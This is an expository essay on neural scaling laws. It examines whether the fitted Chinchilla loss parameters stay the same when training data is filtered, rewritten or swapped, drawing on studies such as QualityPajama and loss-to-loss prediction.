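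Covert and colleagues measured the benefit of a training example by training small classifiers with and without it and averaging the difference in loss over many random datasets of size k. The average benefit was close to c/k^γ, where c and γ varied from one example to another. The Chinchilla formula implies a single rate of decline for the average token, because its derivative, βB/D^(β+1), has one exponent, about 1.37 with the refitted values. Most examples in the study had a γ between 1 and 1.5, but γ varied enough that their ranking by benefit changed as the dataset grew.

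In one experiment with film reviews, Covert and colleagues added 20 examples to small training sets. They chose the examples by their predicted value to a training set of either 100 or 1,000 examples.

| How the 20 examples were chosen | Accuracy gain, starting from 100 examples | Accuracy gain, starting from 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted value at 100 | 2.22 points | 0.06 points |
| Predicted value at 1,000 | 0.88 points | 0.13 points |
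| At random | 1.00 points | 0.03 points |

Covert and colleagues found that the examples that helped most in a small dataset were not the ones that helped most in a larger one. A filter tuned on small runs could therefore change β as well as B, and its advantage could shrink or disappear in a full-size run. They used only simple models and small datasets, so it is not yet known how strongly this affects language models.

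### Weaker assumptions when the distribution differs

When the new text has a different distribution, a team can still keep some of the five numbers. The most restrictive assumption is that only E changes. It would suit text that is inherently harder or easier to predict but that models learn at the same rate. The gap in loss between the old and new text would then be the same for every model size and amount of data.

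A less restrictive option is to keep α and β and refit E, A and B. This assumes that the subset has the same exponents as the full dataset. The assumption has some appeal because, by the averaging result, subsets that share exponents combine into a whole with the same exponents. With α and β fixed, the fit is a linear regression that needs only a few runs.

The team could also keep all five numbers and replace D with an effective token count, mD. If m is 0.5, two new tokens are worth one old token. Using a constant m is the same as multiplying B by m^(−β), so it is a special case of shared exponents. It suits data that differ in quality while the evaluation text stays the same. A constant m may be too simple, though. Kazdan and colleagues propose a theory of near-duplicates in which more capable models gain less from a reworded copy of text they have already seen, so m would fall as models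 improve.

A single pilot run can't show which assumption is right. Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens of new text, has a loss of 2.63 nats, while the refitted law predicts 2.53. The extra 0.10 could come from a higher E or from an m of about 0.51. For 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the unadjusted law predicts 1.974, and the last column of the table gives the forecast under each assumption. The range for shared exponents assumes that none of E, A and B is lower than before.

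| Assumption | Law for the new data | Fewest new runs | Evidence against it | Forecast (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only E changes | E′ + A/N^α + B/D^β | 1 | The gap between old and new losses changes with N or D | 2.074 |
| Exponents are shared | E′ + A′/N^α + B′/D^β | 3 | The reducible terms shrink at different rates on the old and new data | 1.995 to 2.074 |
| Only the effective token count changes | E + A/N^α + B/(mD)^β | 1 | A gap remains even with very large D, or m changes with N or D | 1.995 |

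## Do the numbers stay the same when the training data changes?

Theorists disagree about where the exponents α and β come from, and the answer determines whether a team can reuse them for a selected subset. Some derive the exponents from the structure of the data, which implies that a subset will often have different ones. Others derive them from the way transformers learn, which implies that changing the text affects only the coefficients and E.

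### Theories that derive the exponents from the data

Real examples fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs. One geometric theory treats that part as a surface, or data manifold, whose dimension d is the number of independent ways in which examples vary. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) describes how a network approximates a function on this surface piece by piece. Halving the width of the pieces in every direction requires 2^d times as many, so the width of N pieces is proportional to N^(−1/d). If the network fits a linear function within each piece, the error shrinks with the square of the width, and the squared error with its fourth power. The loss due to limited model size is then proportional to N^(−4/d), and a similar argument gives the same exponent for the number of training examples.

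An exponent of 0.35 would correspond to about 11 dimensions. Text on a single topic presumably varies in fewer ways than the whole web, so under this theory a single-topic subset should have larger exponents. For example, if the number of dimensions fell from 12 to 10, the exponents would rise from 0.33 to 0.40.

In another theory, from *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), a model makes predictions by learning many separate skills, or quanta, and the k-th most common skill is useful with a frequency proportional to k^−(α+1). If a model with N parameters has room for about N skills and learns the most common ones first, the skills it lacks add a loss proportional to N^−α. Limited data also leaves skills unlearned, because a model can learn only those that appear often enough in its training text. The k-th skill appears about D·k^−(α+1) times in D tokens, so the number of learnable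 skills grows as D^(1/(α+1)), and the remaining loss is proportional to D^(−α/(α+1)).

In this theory β equals α/(1+α), which is always smaller than α. The original DeepMind fit was close to this, with an α of 0.34, which implies a β of 0.25, and a fitted β of 0.28. But in the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, β is 0.37, slightly larger than α, so correcting the fitting error removed most of the agreement.

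Under the skills theory, a subset keeps the same exponents if selection removes common and rare skills evenly. For example, if text on one topic uses every tenth skill in the frequency ranking, renumbering those skills changes the coefficients but not the exponents. If selection removes mainly rare skills, the loss falls faster than the old exponents predict, because fewer rare skills are left to learn.

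Brill derives both theories from one model of data, in which possible inputs are points on a grid and random links join neighbouring points where the same function gives the right output. Up to a threshold number of links, the points form many separate clusters whose sizes roughly follow a power law, like the list of skills. Above that threshold, one giant cluster dominates and the manifold theory applies. Selecting a narrow subset could therefore change which theory describes the data. The model doesn't yet give realistic numbers for language. At the threshold, it predicts a data exponent of 1/2 for high-dimensional data, well above the fitted values. Brill tested the model only on simulated datasets.

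Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, calculate the data exponent from two measurable properties of a text collection. One is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance n between them, as n^−κ. The other is how quickly the uncertainty about the next token approaches its limit as the model sees more preceding tokens, as n^−γ. With D training tokens, sampling noise hides any correlation weaker than about 1/√D, so the model can use context only up to a distance proportional to D^(1/(2κ)). If it learns quickly to use the context within that distance, the excess loss is proportional to

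D^(−γ/(2κ))

This expression has no free parameters, and it agreed well with the learning curves of small transformers on TinyStories, a collection of computer-written children's stories, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The measured γ was 0.325 for the stories and 0.265 for the articles. If κ were the same for both, the data exponent would be 23% larger for the stories.

Applying the formula to a subset would require training at least one good model on that subset, because Cagnetta and colleagues estimate γ from a trained model's losses. They also gave their models enough parameters and compute that only the size of the dataset limited them, whereas each Chinchilla run went through its text only once.

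### The proposal that exponents are universal

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that current language models have fixed exponents and that changing the data mainly changes the coefficients. Their loss law separates the model's width m, the length of the vectors that represent each token, from its number of layers ℓ:

L = E + c_D/D^(1/3) + c_m/m + c_ℓ/ℓ

Each exponent comes from a different mechanism. The power of 1/3 comes from softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. As the model puts more probability on a single next token, softmax shrinks the gradients, which slows learning to this rate. The width term arises because a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so the concepts interfere with one another. The depth term arises because the layers do similar work and average out one another's errors.

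A transformer of width m and depth ℓ has about 12m²ℓ parameters. In the best shape, width and depth grow in proportion, so N grows as m³ and both terms shrink as 1/N^(1/3). The law then has the Chinchilla form with α = β = 1/3. The best number of tokens per parameter is (c_D/c_N)³, where c_N is the combined coefficient for model size. This ratio doesn't change with compute, but it is very sensitive to the data, since a 20% larger c_D raises it by 73%.

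Liu and Gore support this with the Chinchilla runs, the Farseer runs and Pythia, an open suite of models trained on the Pile. When they fitted the exponent for training time as a free parameter in four Pythia models, they got values between 0.31 and 0.37. The refitted Chinchilla exponents, 0.35 and 0.37, are also close to 1/3.

This is good evidence that an exponent of 1/3 describes general text reasonably well, but it doesn't test whether the exponent stays the same when only the data changes. The three families also differ in architecture and training recipe, and Liu and Gore leave controlled changes of data for future work. They also exclude Chinchilla runs with too little training data, because they expect the law to hold only for large, well-trained models. In Li, Zheng and colleagues' own fit to the Farseer runs, the data exponent fell as models grew instead of staying near 1/3.

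Liu and Gore suggest that each kind of theory could be right at a different stage of training. They put the data exponents predicted from language statistics at 0.14 to 0.19, which matches early training, when a model's predictions are still spread over many tokens. Later, as the predictions become sharper, the loss follows the steeper law with an exponent of 1/3. If so, exponents could differ between datasets in short pilot runs, but the differences would fade in longer runs.

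| Theory | What determines the exponents | Prediction for a selected subset |
|---|---|---|
| Data manifold | The dimension of the data | Larger exponents if the text varies in fewer ways |
| Skills | How quickly skills become rarer down the list | The same exponents only if selection removes common and rare skills alike |
| Language statistics | The decay of correlations and of uncertainty with distance | A different β if either rate of decay differs |
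| Universality | Softmax, width and depth | The same exponents after enough training, with new E, A and B |

### What the C4 and GitHub experiments measured

Hoffmann and colleagues tested whether their results held on two subsets of MassiveText, the filtered web crawl C4 and the GitHub code. They trained models on each subset alone, with the same tokenizer, and drew IsoFLOP curves for four compute budgets. The best model size grew with compute C as C^0.50 on C4 and C^0.53 on code, close to the exponent of 0.49 they had found for the full mixture. They concluded that their results did not depend on the dataset as long as training stays within one epoch.

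The experiment supports this conclusion for the division of compute, but it can't support it for the loss law. The measured exponent, β/(α+β), determines only the ratio of β to α, which is 1.00 for C4 and 1.13 for code. It doesn't determine the sizes of α and β, or the values of E, A and B. For example, the exponent would be 0.50 for both a dataset with α = β = 0.2 and one with α = β = 0.5, but ten times as much text would cut the finite-data term by 37% for the first and 68% for the second.

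Even the difference of 0.03 between code and web text could be chance, because there were only four compute budgets per dataset and parabola fits can be noisy. If it is real, a thousandfold increase in compute would make the best model for code 23% larger relative to the best model for C4.

*DeepSeek LLM* (2024) drew the opposite conclusion. According to *ScalingFilter* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024), DeepSeek's researchers compared an early version of their own training data, a later version and the public web collection OpenWebText2. The exponent for the best model size was highest for OpenWebText2 and lowest for the early data, which had the poorest quality. DeepSeek's explanation was that good text is more logical and easier to predict after enough training, so extra compute helps more when it goes into a larger model.

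The finding concerns the same ratio, so it does not show whether better text raises β or lowers α. Quality may also not have been the cause, since Porian and colleagues suspect that DeepSeek repeated some of the text in its OpenWebText2 runs.

*ScalingFilter* shows how easy this exponent is to misinterpret. Its method scores each document by how much better a 774-million-parameter model predicts it than a 124-million-parameter one, and keeps the documents with the largest gains. The justification is that a larger β/(α+β) makes loss fall more steeply as model size grows. But the proof holds A and α+β constant, so a larger exponent means a smaller α. The curve is steeper only because the finite-size term is larger, even though that term shrinks more slowly in proportion to its size. The filter raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 48.2% with random selection to 51.3%, but that doesn't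 show that better text has a higher exponent.

Pandey (2024), in *gzip Predicts Data-dependent Scaling Laws*, fitted all five numbers to artificial languages of increasing complexity. Each language came from a set of grammatical rules with fixed probabilities, and Pandey measured its complexity by how much the compression program gzip could shrink it. For each language, Pandey trained models of six sizes, from about 4 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100,000 to 100 million tokens.

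| Compressed size as share of original | α | β | β/(α+β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.053 | 1.307 | 0.55 |
| 0.23 | 0.881 | 1.064 | 0.55 |
| 0.32 | 0.930 | 0.597 | 0.39 |
| 0.45 | 0.882 | 0.596 | 0.40 |
| 0.60 | 0.559 | 0.140 | 0.20 |

Both exponents fall as the language becomes harder to compress, and β falls much faster, so complex data favours longer training over larger models. Code compresses better than ordinary prose, which is consistent with the slightly higher exponent Hoffmann and colleagues found for GitHub. Pandey also built three languages with quite different rules but similar compressibility, and their fitted parameters did not differ significantly.

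These results make it unlikely that the exponents are the same for every dataset, but they are weaker evidence about whether the exponents differ between two subsets of a web crawl. The languages are much simpler than English, and a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 100,000 tokens is far outside normal practice. The fits are also unstable. The printed values of A, B and E appear to be logarithms, in which case one value for E, −1,693, makes E effectively zero.

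### QualityPajama, a study of 23 versions of the web

The largest direct test is in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Ardalani, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which refitted all five numbers for each of 23 datasets. It used over 2,000 models, each trained on a single pass over its text. Most attempts to include quality in the law change only its data term. *Scaling Laws Revisited*, for example, adds a quality parameter, Q.

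They built the datasets, which they call QualityPajama, from about 3 trillion tokens of English web pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Fourteen are filtered versions:

- One filter removes offensive pages.
- A formatting filter removes pages with placeholder text, stray code or too many letters and digits.
- Another splits pages by PageRank, a score based on links from other pages.
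- Deduplication removes exact copies or near-copies, with four thresholds of similarity.
- The last filter sorts pages by average sentence length.

The filters run in sequence, so later datasets have passed through several. For the other nine datasets, the language model Mistral 7B rewrote web pages as clear articles, questions and answers, or textbook chapters. Ardalani and colleagues used each kind of rewritten text alone and in two mixtures with ordinary web pages.

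Every model used the same tokenizer and training recipe, and its loss was measured on the same held-out texts, from Common Crawl and from domains of the Pile such as books, law and medical papers. A difference between two filters therefore can't come from the tokenizer or test set. The table gives some of the fitted values. The last column is calculated from them, for a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens.

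| Training data | A | α | B | β | E | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Filter runs** | | | | | | |
| Starting collection | 1,012 | 0.26 | 1,537 | 0.23 | 0.35 | 9.5 |
| Offensive pages removed | 6,415 | 0.44 | 643 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 7.6 |
| Badly formatted pages also removed | 3,212 | 0.39 | 442 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 7.3 |
| The same, high PageRank only | 1,959 | 0.30 | 210 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 7.8 |
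| The same, all PageRanks, no exact copies | 2,472 | 0.34 | 157 | 0.16 | 0.05 | 5.2 |
| **Rewriting runs** | | | | | | |
| Ordinary web pages | 3,367 | 0.38 | 4,202 | 0.32 | 1.42 | 3.9 |
| One-third questions and answers | 5,445 | 0.41 | 4,791 | 0.34 | 1.41 | 3.4 |
| Two-thirds questions and answers | 14,201 | 0.48 | 4,194 | 0.34 | 1.53 | 3.0 |

All five numbers change from row to row, and not all of the changes are improvements. For example, removing offensive pages raised α, which helps large models, but lowered β, which makes extra data less useful.

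The changes don't match the data theories closely. Ardalani and colleagues reasoned that removing garbled text should lower the dimension of the data and so raise the exponents, but α fell from 0.44 to 0.39 after the formatting filter. They also checked whether the exponents correlated with the distribution of token frequencies, a rough stand-in for the frequencies of skills. The correlation was −0.37 for α and about zero for β. Token frequencies fall off at almost the same rate in the dataset with near-copies removed at a similarity of 0.9 and the one with low-PageRank pages, but β is 0.24 in the first and 0.18 in the second. Token frequencies may be a poor measure of skills, so this counts more against the version of the theory that relies on them than against the theory itself.

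### The 182-fold difference and the changing rankings

Ardalani and colleagues used their fits to find the best number of tokens per parameter at the compute of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This ratio differed by up to 182 times between filtered datasets. The difference is so large partly because, with compute fixed, a model 13.5 times smaller trains on 13.5 times as many tokens, which raises the ratio by 13.5 squared, or about 182.

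It also extrapolates very far. The filter runs stopped at 8 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens, at most about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the calculation assumes the law holds over another factor of about 20,000 in compute. For the two datasets whose exponents differ most, this extrapolation alone multiplies the gap between their best ratios by about 34. The values in the table imply an even larger gap at the same compute, more than a thousandfold between the first two rows, so 182 is not a reliable measurement.

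A large difference in the best ratio wouldn't refute universal exponents either. Under Liu and Gore's law, the ratio depends on the cube of c_D/c_N, so the best ratios for two datasets could differ by a factor of 182 if their values of c_D/c_N differed by a factor of 5.7.

The ranking of datasets also changed with scale. At 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the fitted law predicts a loss of 3.03 for the mixture that is two-thirds questions and answers, and 3.37 for the mixture that is one-third. At the size and training length of the largest Llama 3.1 model, the predicted losses are 1.72 and 1.66, so the order reverses. This happens because E, which matters most when the other terms are small, is 0.12 higher for the two-thirds mixture.

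Such reversals are plausible, and any two laws with different exponents or different values of E can produce one. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024), which studied models trained on images and captions, also found that the best filter depended on compute. In that study, longer training repeated the best data so many times that lower-quality new data became more useful. QualityPajama's models saw each page only once, so its reversals must have a different cause. But in the question-and-answer example, the order changes only beyond the largest runs, and that change depends on E, the hardest of the five numbers to estimate.

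The claims about compute savings need even more caution. Ardalani and colleagues report that removing exact copies left 83% of the text and made training 100 times as compute-efficient. If the model learned nothing from a second copy of a page, removing the copies would help about as much as training on 20% more tokens, so a hundredfold gain would require the copies to seriously harm training.

### How much of the shift comes from the fitting?

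Part of the shift could come from the trade-off between coefficients and exponents, which would make A rise with α, and B with β, even in fits to very similar data. Ardalani and colleagues found that both pairs tended to rise together. Across the filters, the rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order, was 0.88 between A and α and 0.96 between B and β. Across the rewritten datasets, it was 0.93 and 0.97, respectively.

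The trade-off can't fully explain the printed values. If it did, the finite-size term near the middle of the range would be about the same for every dataset, but at 1 billion parameters it is 4.6 for the starting collection and 0.7 after offensive pages are removed.

However, those printed values can't be ordinary losses. Ardalani and colleagues don't state the unit, but their tokenizer has about 128,000 tokens, so a model that guessed uniformly would have a loss of 11.8 nats, or 17 bits, per token. For their smallest model, with 176 million parameters, trained on 1 billion tokens of the starting collection, the fitted law gives about 21, and a trained model can't be that much worse than guessing. For 1 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the filter fits give 4.6 to 9.5, while Besiroglu and colleagues' refit gives 2.37 nats. The rewriting runs give 3.0 to 3.9, which would be plausible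 in bits, or in nats if the test text is hard to predict.

Averaging might explain the high values. Ardalani and colleagues fitted the law separately for each test set, and some of the published numbers may be averages over those fits. Putting the average A and average α into the law doesn't give the average loss. Suppose one test set has A = 100 and α = 0.20, and another has A = 10,000 and α = 0.42. At 1 billion parameters, their finite-size terms are 1.6 and 1.7, but the averages, A = 5,050 and α = 0.31, give 8.2. The paper also prints two values of α for the starting collection, 0.26 in a figure and 0.35 in a table, so the published numbers don't all come from one fit.

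Comparing these values of E with the entropy of text requires knowing their unit. If the losses for the rewriting runs are in bits, an E of 1.42 is 0.98 nats, about half the refitted Chinchilla value. If they are in nats, 1.42 is about a fifth below that value. The E of 0.05 after removing exact copies is implausible in either unit, because it would mean that web text is almost perfectly predictable.

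Ardalani and colleagues investigated the low values of E. They fitted the law to 299 pairs of training and test sets, with about 40 runs per pair, and E was below 0.1 for 59% of the pairs. This happened in 82% of pairs with fewer than 30 runs but only 26% of those with more than 45. When the test text came from the same source as the training text, E fell to zero unless the runs reached at least 2 billion parameters and 5 billion tokens. When they trained on filtered web pages and tested on mathematics, E fell to zero however many runs they included. E should have been higher in that case, because a model that has perfectly learned one kind of text still has extra loss when predicting another.

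Ardalani and colleagues repeated the fits with a penalty that pulls E towards a positive target, to check whether the other numbers had moved only because E was poorly fitted. They also limited the influence of outliers and resampled the runs. The share of pairs with an E below 0.1 fell from 59% to 3.3%, and predictions for runs outside each resample improved for 98% of pairs. The fitted numbers still differed between datasets, and the differences were fairly consistent across test sets. They conclude that the shifts reflect real differences in the data, not just unstable fitting.

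The argument is reasonable, but the penalty has a weakness. The target for E is 5% of a quantity based on single-token frequencies, and they chose 5% to match the range of observed losses. If that quantity is 10 bits, the target is 0.35 nats, so the new E isn't an estimate of the text's entropy either. The target also depends on how far each training set differs from the test text, so it varies between datasets and could itself make their fitted numbers differ. Fitting two random subsets of one dataset in the same way would show how large a difference to expect when the distribution hasn't changed.

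The fitted numbers also depend on which model sizes and token counts are in the grid of training runs, even for the same text, as Videau and colleagues found. Ardalani and colleagues trained the rewriting models with up to 3 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, while the filter models had up to 8 billion parameters and 40 billion tokens. Ordinary web pages have a β of 0.32 in the rewriting runs, but none of the filter runs in the table has a β above 0.23. Comparing two filters, or two rewritten datasets, is therefore much safer than comparing a filter with a rewritten dataset.

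Within each group, there is good evidence that changing the data changes the fitted law, but weaker evidence about which of the five numbers changed, especially for the filters. Ardalani and colleagues ranked the filters by each fitted number and compared the rankings from different test sets. The average correlation was only 0.32 to 0.46, so a filter with a high α on books may not have a high α on legal text. For the rewritten datasets, the correlation was 0.76 to 0.91 for the coefficients and exponents but 0.54 for E.

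In the separate table of exponents, β is between 0.18 and 0.25 for 12 of the filtered datasets. If those values are right, ten times as much text removes 34% of the finite-data term at the low end of that range and 44% at the high end. But these values come from runs of at most 40 billion tokens, and they are nearer to the 0.14 to 0.19 predicted from language statistics than to 1/3. The rewriting runs were up to five times as long, and their published values of β are between 0.29 and 0.34. Liu and Gore's two stages of training would produce this pattern, but the different range of model sizes could also produce it. Longer runs on the filtered datasets, with the same model sizes for every dataset, would show whether the exponents converge.

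## Can a law fitted on one dataset be converted into a law for another?

Even if all five parameters change with the training data, they may change together in a way that a team could measure with a few runs. The team could then convert its old law instead of fitting a new one. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues, 2024) looked for such a relation by comparing losses rather than fitted parameters.

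### A power law between two losses

They trained models on two datasets and paired those with the same number of parameters N and tokens D, and therefore the same compute. The two losses followed

L₁ − E₁ = K·(L₀ − E₀)^κ

Here L₀ is the loss of the model trained and tested on dataset 0, and L₁ is the corresponding loss for dataset 1. E₀ and E₁ are the irreducible losses from separate fits, and subtracting them leaves the reducible losses. K is the reducible loss on dataset 1 when the reducible loss on dataset 0 is 1 nat. The exponent κ is the slope on logarithmic axes, so when the reducible loss on dataset 0 falls by 1%, the one on dataset 1 falls by about κ%. Brandfonbrener and colleagues call this a shifted power law because the power law holds only after the irreducible losses are subtracted.

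The study covers six datasets, with 88 models trained on each. The models have 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters and were trained with up to 4.84 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, using the same tokenizer and training recipe throughout. In the table, E, α and β come from Chinchilla fits to each dataset, and K and κ convert the loss on FineWeb-Edu into the loss on the dataset in that row.

| Dataset | Main content | E | α | β | K | κ |
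|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | Educational web pages | 2.00 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FineWeb | Web pages | 2.15 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| SlimPajama | Web pages, books, code | 2.01 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 1.05 | 0.97 |
| SmolLM Corpus | Web pages, synthetic textbooks, code | 1.55 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| ProofPile 2 | Mathematics and science | 1.33 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 1.07 |
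| StarCoder | Code | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 1.10 |

The irreducible loss varies most. The data exponent β hardly varies, and α is clearly higher only for mathematics and code. This is much less variation than Ardalani and colleagues found among their filtered web datasets.

The first two rows are directly relevant to selected subsets, because FineWeb-Edu consists of the FineWeb pages that a classifier rated as educational. K and κ are both almost exactly 1, so this selection lowered the loss by about 0.2 nats at every scale and changed little else. The fitted values of B look very different, at 7,160 for FineWeb-Edu and 4,200 for FineWeb, but most of that difference offsets the difference in β. The simplest assumption about a subset, that only E changes, was therefore nearly right here, though one filter is not enough to establish a rule.

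### What the relation implies for the five numbers

Suppose dataset 0 follows the Chinchilla law. Substituting it into the relation gives

L₁ = E₁ + K·(A/N^α + B/D^β)^κ

If κ is 1, dataset 1 also follows the Chinchilla law, with the same exponents and with coefficients KA and KB. This is more restrictive than assuming only shared exponents, because A and B must change by the same factor. Only E₁ and K are new, so two runs could determine them.

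If κ is not 1, the exponents change. With unlimited data, the reducible loss is K·A^κ/N^(κα), so the exponent for model size becomes κα. Likewise, the exponent for data becomes κβ. The new law also no longer has the Chinchilla form, because the bracket raised to the power κ does not split into one term in N and one in D. For κ = 2, for example, expanding it produces the extra term 2K·AB/(N^α·D^β), so the value of extra text depends on model size.

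For this reason, Brandfonbrener and colleagues used the coupled formula of Kaplan and colleagues with an irreducible loss added:

L = E + [(A/N)^(α/β) + B/D]^β

Raising the reducible part to the power κ and multiplying it by K gives another law of the same form, with

α₁ = κα₀, β₁ = κβ₀, A₁ = K^(1/(κα₀))·A₀ and B₁ = K^(1/(κβ₀))·B₀

We can check this by converting their fitted law for FineWeb-Edu into one for StarCoder, using K = 0.63 and κ = 1.10. A and B have different units here than in the Chinchilla formula, so the values aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

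| | FineWeb-Edu, fitted | Converted to StarCoder | StarCoder, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.97 | 0.85 (taken from the fit) | 0.85 |
| A | 66.8 million | 24.0 million | 22.3 million |
| α | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| B | 890 million | 357 million | 378 million |
| β | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.47 |

For a model with 3.3 billion parameters trained on 50 billion tokens, the web law predicts a loss of 2.22 nats. The converted law and the law fitted to the code runs both predict 0.99. Most of the difference comes from E, which the conversion formulas don't supply, so a team has to estimate it from runs on the new data.

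The relation is compatible with formulas other than that of Brandfonbrener and colleagues. The formula that Videau and colleagues proposed, E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k, also keeps its form under the conversion, with α and β unchanged and k replaced by κk. Brandfonbrener and colleagues write at one point that only their formula is compatible, though elsewhere they leave room for others.

### The same best model size for every dataset

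Because L₁ depends on N and D only through L₀ and rises whenever L₀ rises, the N and D that minimise one loss for a fixed compute budget also minimise the other. The best model size for that budget is therefore the same for both datasets. This holds for any increasing relation between the two losses, whatever the values of K and κ.

The choice of formula affects how much the six datasets appear to differ in their best model size. At 10²¹ FLOP, the datasets nearly agree under the published coupled fits, which give best sizes between about 3.4 and 4.2 billion parameters. The Chinchilla fits to the same runs give a wider range, about 2.3 to 4.1 billion, with the lowest values for mathematics and code.

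Other studies contradict the claim that the best model size never changes. Pandey's artificial languages had very different best sizes, and Ardalani and colleagues reported large differences between filters, although their figures rest on a very long extrapolation. For code, studies disagree on the direction of the difference. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best model size grows slightly faster with compute on code than on web text, but the Chinchilla fit to StarCoder implies slower growth, with an exponent of 0.45 against 0.50 for FineWeb-Edu.

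A team can test the claim without fitting any law. If two runs with quite different model sizes N and token counts D reach the same loss on the old dataset, two runs with those same values of N and D on the new dataset should also reach the same loss as each other.

### How well a conversion predicts

Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested extrapolation by training a model with 3.3 billion parameters on each dataset, using 10²¹ FLOP, about 20 times the largest budget in the fits. The curves predicted the large models' losses well. But the prediction for the new dataset uses the large model's measured loss on the old dataset, so the test shows that the relation between datasets holds at 20 times the compute. Predicting both losses from small runs would be harder.

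They also compared a conversion with a fresh fit when only eight runs on the new dataset were available. The conversion used those eight runs to estimate E₁, K and κ, and took everything else from the 88 runs on the old dataset. They scored each law against all 88 runs on the new dataset.

| Method | Runs on the new dataset | R² across the six datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion | 8 | 0.986 to 0.991 |
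| Fresh law | 8 | 0.450 to 0.975 |
| Fresh law | 88 | 0.987 to 0.992 |

The conversion did almost as well as a fit to eleven times as many runs. However, fitting all five constants afresh to eight runs is a weak baseline, and the comparison leaves out the natural alternative of keeping α and β and refitting only E, A and B. An R² of 0.99 is also less precise than it looks, because the typical error is still a tenth of the standard deviation of the losses. If that standard deviation is 0.4 nats, the typical error is 0.04 nats, more than twice the reduction in loss Chinchilla would get from doubling its parameter count.

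Across all pairs of datasets, κ ranged from 0.88 to 1.13. Brandfonbrener and colleagues consider this far enough from 1 to matter for extrapolation. According to the FineWeb-Edu law, 20 times the compute roughly halves the reducible loss. If κ is actually 1.10, assuming κ = 1 would then overestimate the reducible loss on code by about 7%, or 0.01 nats. A longer extrapolation would increase the error.

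Whether κ differs from 1 is less certain, because its fitted value depends on the estimate of E₀. Over the budgets in these fits, the lowest reducible loss on FineWeb-Edu falls from about 1.6 to 0.5 nats. If the estimate of E₀ were 0.1 nats too low, a true κ of 1 would appear as about 1.12. Brandfonbrener and colleagues say that where their fits fail, the likely reason is a poor estimate of the irreducible loss. Some of the apparent change in exponents between datasets could therefore come from errors in estimating E.

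### Predicting the loss on other text

The same kind of power law can relate losses measured on other text. Each case has its own K and κ, and each of the two losses has its own floor, which is the loss an unlimited model trained on that data would reach on that text.

| Relation | Known loss | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Train-to-train | Model trained on dataset 0, measured on dataset 0 | Model trained on dataset 1, measured on dataset 1 |
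| Train-to-test | Model trained on dataset 0, measured on dataset 0 | The same model, measured on other text |
| Test-to-test | Model trained on dataset 0, measured on a test | Model trained on dataset 1, measured on the same test |

A train-to-test relation describes a single training dataset, so it can't by itself predict the effect of changing the data. It shows how far training on one kind of text helps with another. Models trained on web pages with little code kept improving on code, but each further reduction in their web loss improved their performance on code by less.

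On some tests, the opposite happened. For ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, κ was 0.36. Lowering the FineWeb-Edu loss by 0.01 nats lowered the loss on the correct answers by about 0.017 when the FineWeb-Edu loss was 2.97, and by about 0.041 when it was 2.22. Brandfonbrener and colleagues suggest that such questions resemble rare parts of the training text, which only larger or longer-trained models learn.

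The floors also depend on the training data. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues, the fitted floor was 2.12 nats after training on FineWeb-Edu and 2.48 after training on StarCoder. Under these fits, no amount of extra code would close the 0.36-nat gap. Someone who trains on a selected subset therefore can't assume that E stays the same, even if they measure loss on the same general text as before.

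Brandfonbrener and colleagues used the relations to predict how the 3.3-billion-parameter models would do on four tests. FineWeb-Edu was the old dataset, and they used eight small runs on each new one. The table gives the average error relative to the measured loss. The last column gives the error from assuming that the new model does as well as the FineWeb-Edu model.

| Test | From FineWeb-Edu training loss | From FineWeb-Edu test loss | Curve in compute, new runs only | Fresh law, new runs only | No change |
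|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 1.6% | 1.2% | 1.7% | 2.1% | 9.2% |
| ARC-Easy | 10.2% | 17.6% | 14.3% | 16.8% | 24.8% |
| MMLU, humanities | 2.8% | 23.1% | 4.4% | 4.7% | 11.0% |
| MMLU, science | 6.4% | 6.4% | 5.9% | 7.6% | 11.5% |

Predictions that started from the training loss were more accurate than a newly fitted law on all four tests, though mostly by a small margin. Predictions that started from the test loss were much less reliable. On the humanities questions, their error was twice the error from assuming no change, probably because both the known and the predicted losses were noisy.

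### Which choices change the relation

K and κ could depend on the training recipe as well as the data, so a team might have to re-estimate them whenever it changed its recipe. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues investigated this in *LLMs on the Line* (2025), using over 6,000 checkpoints (copies of models saved during training). They plotted each model's loss on one text against its loss on another, changed one part of the training setup, and checked whether the new models fell on the same curve.

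Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially, except when the change was deduplication. Models trained on the Pile and on a deduplicated version of it fell on the same curve, as one would expect if removing copies leaves the distribution nearly the same. Replacing a transformer with Mamba, a quite different architecture, moved the curve only slightly. Model size, context length, learning rate, weight decay and the learning-rate schedule had almost no effect.

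The tokenizer's effect is less clear. The preprint describes it as moderate and reports that even treating the special tokens at the start and end of a text differently could shift the curve. In the abstract published at ICML, a machine-learning conference, Mayilvahanan and colleagues list the tokenizer among the factors that generally have limited impact.

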